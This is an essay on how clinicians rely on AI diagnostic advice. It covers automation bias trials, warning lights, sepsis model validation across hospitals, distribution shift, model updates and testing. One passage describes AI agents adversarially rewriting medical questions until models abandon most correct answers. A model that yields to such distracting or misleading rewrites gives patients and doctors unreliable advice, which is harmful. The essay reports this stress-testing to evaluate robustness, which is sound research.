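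Rejecting right advice is also harmful. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. Sánchez reports an even larger gap in a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases. Physicians scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. When an advisor is this accurate, an explanation that only persuades doctors to follow it could do a lot of good, but it wouldn't help them catch its remaining mistakes.

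### Physicians trained to question ChatGPT

Clinicians might reject more wrong advice if they understood language models better. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources.

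Half of the physicians had access to correct recommendations for all six patients. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians offered correct recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected scores only for the three patients with wrong recommendations, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those patients. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

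Nobody in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much of the 14-point difference came from following bad advice and how much from missing out on good advice. If a physician would have scored 75 percent unaided, good recommendations would add about 10 points and the flawed set would subtract only about 2, so most of the difference would come from missing out on good advice. If the physician would have scored 84 percent unaided, good recommendations would add about 1 point and the flawed set would subtract nearly 11, so most of the difference would come from following bad advice.

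The trial shows that physicians with general training in how language models fail can still be misled by wrong advice. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare against. A physician who knows that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes can't tell from that alone which three of six recommendations are wrong.

### Ten correct answers in a row

Clinicians also form expectations from the advice they have already seen. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists first read 10 mammograms with correct suggestions. They then read 40 more, 12 of them with a wrong suggestion.

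| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten correct suggestions are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent, and in this experiment they were also unrepresentative. An advisor that is wrong 30 percent of the time has only a 3 percent chance of getting all ten cases right (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). The radiologists therefore formed a much better first impression than the later advice justified. A hospital that introduces a tool with a few impressive demonstrations could mislead its doctors in the same way.

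The experiment can't show how much the initial run of correct suggestions mattered, because every radiologist saw the same ten. No group began with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions or knew how often to expect errors. Some radiologists might have followed the wrong suggestions even without that misleading start. A trial of how track records affect reliance would need to show different groups different records.

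The results do suggest that experience helps people resist wrong advice, and a smaller study of brain scans supports this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Rated these scans unremarkable without AI | Rated them unremarkable with AI |
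|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

All three groups did about equally well on these scans without AI. The false alarms strongly affected the inexperienced readers but did not affect the very experienced ones. The same readers assessed the scans with and without AI, so this study provides better evidence than the mammography experiment that the AI changed people's judgement, although it involved only a few readers at each level of experience.

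Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a similar pattern with software that shows its evidence. The software underlines sentences in a child's records that seem to match the diagnostic criteria for autism, such as a sentence saying that a boy rarely interacts with other children, and suggests a diagnosis based on the matched criteria. A clinician can check each underlined sentence by reading it. Twenty-one clinicians assessed four children each, two with the software and two without.

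When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right in only 4 of 6 decisions (67 percent), and trainees in 0 of 4, so both figures rest on very few decisions. Clinicians were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right. The study shows that people can accept a wrong conclusion even when its supposed evidence is in front of them. But it didn't compare underlined evidence with a suggestion alone, so it can't show whether the underlining helped.

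In these three studies, clinicians seem to have resisted wrong advice mainly by using their own knowledge. This fits the experiments with crowd workers, in which a warning about the AI's weaknesses helped people who could already tell the birds apart. Inexperienced doctors would most need a warning about an advisor's errors, but they may also be the least able to act on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether doctors should form an opinion before they see the advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians became especially deferential when they saw a language model's explanation first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnoses, while those made after doctors had formed a hypothesis had little effect. Both findings could be correct if early advice has more influence, which would help when the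 advice is right and do harm when it is wrong. The best time to show advice would then depend on how often the advisor errs on the kind of patient being treated.

### A warning attached to each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues, the group behind the 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested a way to protect physicians from planted errors. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. All the physicians assessed six written cases adapted from real patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a score with a coloured light.

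The researchers set the lights by asking three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, how confident they were in each recommendation. They then averaged the answers, as Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for the trial explains:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
- Orange meant that it was higher than that but below 100 percent.
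- Green meant that all three models were 100 percent confident.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Unlike the 2025 trial, this one gave both groups equally flawed advice, so the added information accounts for the difference. Of the clinician trials described here, it provides the clearest evidence that telling clinicians something about an advisor's reliability improves their decisions when much of the advice is wrong.

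The overall accuracy figure probably contributed less than the lights because it was the same for all six patients, so it couldn't show physicians which recommendations to doubt. It could have misled them, since the model does well on standard tests but was wrong half the time here. But everyone in the treatment group saw both the figure and the lights, so the trial can't separate their effects.

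The lights were based on three models' assessments of each recommendation, not on how often ChatGPT had been wrong about similar patients. This makes them closer to an automatic check than a track record. The result is therefore stronger evidence for warnings about individual recommendations than for track records, although a detailed record could be used to generate similar warnings. For example, the software could show a red light whenever the patient has advanced kidney disease and the advisor has performed poorly for such patients.

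Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and GPT-5.1 then helped judge the result. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 is likely to miss it, and the other two models may have learned the same wrong association. A green light could then make a physician more confident in bad advice. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to repeat the trial with errors that ChatGPT made unprompted.

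The trial had no group that saw explanations instead of warnings, so it doesn't show which works better.

### Performance figures against explanations

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, did compare them directly. They recruited 121 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who see patients remotely. The participants used a list of symptoms and a smartphone photograph of the throat to decide whether people with sore throats had a streptococcal infection.

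For the first four patients, participants had the Centor score, a standard rule that estimates the likelihood of strep throat from a patient's age and symptoms. For the next four, they saw a positive or negative diagnosis from an imitation AI, along with one of three kinds of information. One group saw the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values beside those of a rapid strep test. A second group saw a bar chart of how much four visible signs, such as pus and enlarged tonsils, had contributed to the diagnosis. A third group saw photographs of four other patients, two with the same diagnosis and two with the opposite one.

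| Information shown with the AI's diagnosis | Patients with strep identified | Patients without strep identified | Agreement with the AI | Patients without strep sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance figures | 62% | 77% | 69% | 45% |
| Contribution of each sign | 60% | 65% | 63% | 51% |
| Similar and contrasting photographs | 62% | 90% | 76% | 40% |

Participants shown performance figures did not differ significantly from those shown either kind of explanation on any of these measures. Those shown the photographs identified patients without strep more accurately and agreed with the AI more often than those shown the bar chart. All three groups gave similar ratings for their trust in the AI and their understanding of it.

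These results don't show which kind of information helps clinicians reject wrong advice, because the AI was right about every patient. If a format had made participants follow the AI without thinking, they would have scored 100 percent. The results therefore can't show whether the photographs helped participants recognise a healthy throat or only made the AI more persuasive.

The study was also a weak test of track records. The researchers made up overall figures within a clinically acceptable range and showed participants the same ones for every patient. The figures did not include separate results for children or blurred photographs, so they gave participants no reason to doubt one diagnosis more than another. They did include a useful comparison with a familiar test, which the pathologists using the prostate cancer tool had lacked.

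The large improvement over the Centor score is also weak evidence about the effect of explanations. Participants identified only 10 percent of the patients with strep when using the score, compared with about 60 percent with the AI. But the score gave even the infected patients a likelihood of just 11 to 17 percent, so a participant who trusted it would have said that they probably did not have strep, whereas the AI gave the right diagnosis. Each part of the study also used a different set of four patients, and no group saw the AI's diagnoses without supporting information.

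In a fair comparison, some clinicians would see the AI's reasons for its advice, others would see its record for each kind of patient, and both groups would get the same mix of right and wrong advice. None of the trials described here did this. The closest tests of such a record are the experiments on behaviour descriptions, but their participants were not clinicians.

These trials measured what clinicians decided after receiving the advice. None asked them to predict the advisor's answer for an altered version of a patient's case, or to say in advance which patients it would get wrong. When an experienced radiologist rejected a false alarm, she may have known that the AI tends to mistake a harmless widening of a blood vessel for an aneurysm, or she may just have recognised the widening herself. Her decision would count as a success either way, but if she had only recognised the widening,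 she wouldn't know to be careful with the AI's next answer about a vessel she found harder to read.

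## Whether a record holds for patients and versions it did not cover

A doctor who has seen an advisor get 300 patients right in a row can put its error rate below about 1 percent, but only for similar patients, described in the same way to the same software. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it is later used on. The new patients may differ from the old ones, hospital staff may collect the data differently, or a doctor may word her question differently. A good record can also stop applying when the developer changes the software.

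### The Epic sepsis model at different hospitals

Researchers often judge a risk score by its area under the curve, or AUC. For the Epic Sepsis Model, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic's documents put the AUC of the first version of its sepsis model between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of only 0.63 for their own hospital. They attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset, rather than to differences between patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had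 dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore measured how well the model identified sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) analysed 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before doctors began ordering tests or treatment for sepsis. The earlier scores had less information behind them, which may account for some of the fall. Still, the last figure is the one that a doctor needs if she wants a warning about patients she isn't yet worried about.

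Epic replied that the Michigan team had set the alert threshold too low and had not tuned the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The team used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at 6 and would have missed more. Raising the threshold would not have changed the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

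Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score above which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
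|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's figures were about right on average, and the new version did better than the old one everywhere. But a doctor who moved from Emory to Michigan and kept treating 37 as the worrying score would miss many patients the model could have flagged. Wong and colleagues think the model does better with patients who arrive with sepsis than with those who develop it in hospital, who are more common at large referral centres. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study, which found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients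 with several conditions.

Alerts can be right less often in one hospital than in another even if the model works equally well in both. Suppose it catches 60 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 7.1 percent of patients have sepsis, 31 percent of the patients it flags will have it. In a second hospital, where 2.2 percent of patients have sepsis, only 12 percent of those flagged will. A doctor who learned to take the alerts seriously in the first hospital would rely on them too much in the second.

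The record also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour of a visit. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable during that hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up between 10 and 30 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

### Five patients scanned by 20 people

An advisor that reads images depends on whoever produces them. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, had 20 medical students and doctors in Copenhagen scan the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid gland and each assigned to one ultrasound machine. The participants froze the picture they thought best and marked the lump, and Samsung's S-Detect software then labelled it "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". Earlier studies of the software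 had mostly used images that very experienced operators had taken and selected.

The software was right 71.3 percent of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on who held the probe. Those figures sound more dramatic than they are. With five patients each, 40 percent means two right answers and 100 percent means five. The software's accuracy also varied by patient:

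| Patient's diagnosis | Scans that the software labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer | 15% |
| Benign enlargement, first patient | 90% |
| Cyst | 100% |
| Benign tumour | 100% |
| Benign enlargement, second patient | 55% |

If all 20 operators were equally good, everyone's scans would have these same chances of a correct label. Each operator would have a 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.55 ≈ 7 percent chance of getting all five right and a 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.45 ≈ 4 percent chance of getting only two right. Among 20 operators, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one got all five right and a 54 percent chance that at least one got only two. The range therefore doesn't show that some people consistently get better answers from the software. The experienced doctors (72.2 percent) also didn't do significantly better than the students (74.4 percent).

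The experiment shows that the software can change its answer about a patient when someone else does the scan. For the second patient with a benign enlargement, it was wrong nearly half the time. It also missed the one cancer in 85 percent of scans, though one cancer is far too few to estimate how often it misses cancers in general.

A change of equipment can have a similar effect. In *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, Li and Wang (2026) describe a model that read the same 100 slides of thyroid cells with an AUC of 0.978 from slide scanner images and 0.895 from smartphone photographs. Training the model on images with varied colours raised the smartphone figure to 0.960, so developers can sometimes fix such a problem once they know about it.

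### Wording and irrelevant details

A chatbot's input includes the doctor's own message, so how the doctor writes may affect the advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested this effect with patients' messages. They made nine kinds of change, such as typos, extra spaces, informal grammar and missing gender markers, across more than 6,700 clinical scenarios, Medical Economics reports. According to Futurism, the changes made four language models, including GPT-4, 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home.

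Some of the changes were partly relevant. One added the phrase "I thought I was going to die", and a feeling of impending death can be a symptom of a heart attack. But that would be a reason for more urgent care, and the models tended to recommend less urgent care overall.

Purkayastha and colleagues made six versions of each of their 150 exam questions by adding a sentence about the patient's race and sex, then compared each model's answers with its answer to the original question. Of 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3 percent) were different. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the added sentence could contradict the rest of the question. It also gave the patient's age, and the software inserted 45 if it could not find an age in the expected place. One version of a question about a young woman with double vision therefore introduced a 45-year-old white man and then described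 a 25-year-old woman. MedGemma's answer to this question changed in four of the six versions, but such contradictions might confuse a doctor too.

Random variation may explain many of the other changes, since these models sometimes give different answers to the same question. To measure the effect of race or sex, the researchers would have needed to add a neutral sentence for comparison and ask each version many times.

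Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Six models lost accuracy, with drops ranging from 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. The two models built to reason at length before answering had the smallest drops. Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. But rejecting every other option is harder than recognising the right one, and the researchers did not test how much doctors' scores would fall.

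Newer models are steadier in some respects. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on two sets of medical questions. Shuffling the answer options lowered these three models' accuracy by at most 2.5 points. But when the researchers removed the correct option, the models often picked a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Gemini did so for 8 percent of questions in the easier set, and GPT-5.5 for 41 percent in the harder one. Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the easier questions correctly, but it still gave an answer 22 percent of the time when the researchers removed necessary context, so a doctor who leaves something out of her message can't count on the advisor to notice.

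These tests date from July 2026, before the current leading models were released, and they did not repeat the experiments with typos or with race and sex. It is therefore unclear how strongly the newest models react to such details.

### New versions

An update that makes an advisor more accurate can make its user less accurate. Suppose a doctor knows that an advisor made 20 errors in 100 patients, 15 of them among the 30 men over sixty. She diagnoses those men herself, with 80 percent accuracy, and follows the advisor for everyone else. The developer then releases a version that makes only 10 errors, but on different patients.

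| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor's errors among 30 men over sixty | 15 | 1 |
| Advisor's errors among the other 70 patients | 5 | 9 |
| Advisor's accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Doctor's errors if she keeps her old rule | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 9 = 15 |

If she learned about the change and followed the new version for everyone, she would make 10 errors. Until then, she is worse off than before the update.

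Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that such updates can make people and AI perform worse together. They proposed measuring how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the example, the old version was right about 80 patients. Suppose the new version's nine errors outside the group of older men are all new, and its one error inside the group is one the old version also made. The new version is then still right about 71 of those 80 patients, which makes its compatibility 71/80, or 89 percent. A developer who announced only that accuracy had risen from 80 to 90 percent would be leaving out that the new version is wrong about nine patients whom the old version got right.

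An update can improve a model and still make what doctors have learned about it out of date, as the Epic model shows. Michigan's alerts for the first version started at a score of 6. With the second version, catching 60 percent of cases there requires a threshold of 14, so a doctor's sense of which scores are high no longer applies. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions' overall performance, but not how many patients the old version would have caught and the new one misses. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first, so a doctor who changes jobs may meet a different model under the same name.

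Developers replace language models much more often. Epocrates summarises a study of models tested during 2025, in which newer models did better than earlier ones at clinical reasoning but kept the same basic weaknesses. This is somewhat reassuring, because the doctor can learn weaknesses that persist. But a model can improve on average and still make new mistakes, and there is little direct evidence on how often updates to medical chatbots introduce them.

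### Local validation and monitoring

People who favour track records can reply that these are all arguments for keeping better records. If a model performs differently in another hospital, that hospital can test it. If performance may change over time, someone can keep measuring it.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this for the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. They trained the model on about 250,000 of the group's past visits. They then ran it on 198,494 new visits over five and a half months without showing its scores to clinicians, so the scores could not influence treatment.

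The model's AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis it was trained to predict, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other common definitions. But in 68 percent of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and such patients are easy to tell apart from the seriously ill. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital, the AUC was only 0.75. A doctor on a ward needs this figure, and she could not have worked it out from Epic's overall results.

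A smaller hospital would struggle to do the same. The group's two smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in those months, or about 51 each. To measure the share of cases that the model catches to within 5 percentage points, when the true share is 60 percent, a hospital needs

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369 cases

At that rate, it would take more than three years. Small hospitals could pool their results, but then each would again be relying on other hospitals' patients. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study called on health systems to pay for data scientists who can do this work, Fierce Healthcare reports. It also warned that more complex models might make local testing impossible, which would leave the responsibility with developers. Local testing has remained possible for the second Epic model, which is more complex than the first. To test a chatbot, though,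 a hospital would need doctors to judge written answers one by one, because it can't simply compare a score with what later happened to the patient.

Monitoring detects a problem only after it has affected some patients. Suppose an advisor's error rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent, and a hospital investigates whenever it finds 13 or more errors in a batch of 150 patients. The hospital will detect the change in about three out of four batches. If nothing has changed, about 4 percent of batches will trigger a false alarm. If the error rate doubles only for patients with advanced kidney disease, who make up 4 percent of all patients, the hospital will need to see about 3,750 patients to collect a batch of 150 with the disease. Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model's performance every week and found no decline, but nobody updated the software during that period.

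Using an advisor can also distort its record. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise when the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests the effect was small there. But Wong and colleagues say the general problem has no standard solution. For thyroid tools, Li and Wang point out that a hospital must also follow up the patients who never have surgery to learn which cancers the software missed.

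### Testing on deliberately varied patients

Testers can add unusual patients to the record without waiting for them to arrive. They can take the man in his forties with chest pain, change his age to 65, and see what the advisor answers. If they do this for enough patients and enough changes, the record will cover many patients it would otherwise have missed.

If each of the 13 features in the heart disease data had two values, a patient would have 13 variants that differ in one feature and 78 that differ in two, so 100 patients would have 9,100 variants. A language model can answer all of them ten times over at little cost. But a clinician who spent one minute per variant would need about 150 hours to decide the right answers, and many of the invented patients would have no scan or later history to check those answers against.

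When a change should make no difference, such as a typo, testers only need to check whether the answer stays the same, once someone has confirmed that the altered version makes sense. Bedi and colleagues started with 100 exam questions and kept 68 after a clinician reviewed the altered versions. Purkayastha and colleagues had no clinician check theirs, so no one caught the version that introduced the 25-year-old woman as a middle-aged man.

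Software can also search for changes to a question that make a model answer it wrongly. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, built a system in which AI agents rewrite a question that a model has answered correctly. The agents add distracting stories, misleading hints or impossible measurements, then check the model's response and try again, for up to five rounds. They got models to abandon 94 percent of their correct answers.

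The agents kept trying until something worked, so that figure doesn't mean a doctor's next patient has a 94 percent chance of a wrong answer. If each attempt had only a 30 percent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). The method is good at finding weaknesses, but testers have to try each one on ordinary patients to learn how often it matters.

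Varied test cases are most useful when the software changes. Collecting real outcomes for a new version takes months, but testers can run the same few thousand cases through it on the day of its release, calculate its compatibility with the old version, and list the kinds of patient for whom it has become worse. A hospital could then warn its doctors or go back to the old version, a step Li and Wang advise planning for before an update. This requires the developer to announce updates and keep the old version available. The testers also have to keep their cases private, because developers soon start to optimise their models for well-known tests, as Pan and colleagues warn.

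Written variants can't reproduce the effect of a different operator using the ultrasound probe. To test that, several people have to scan each patient, as they did in Copenhagen. With 20 operators and ten minutes per scan, covering five patients took nearly 17 hours. Covering 300 patients the same way would take 1,000 hours. Using three operators per patient would reduce that to 150 hours, but the hospital would have to repeat the work if it bought a different machine.
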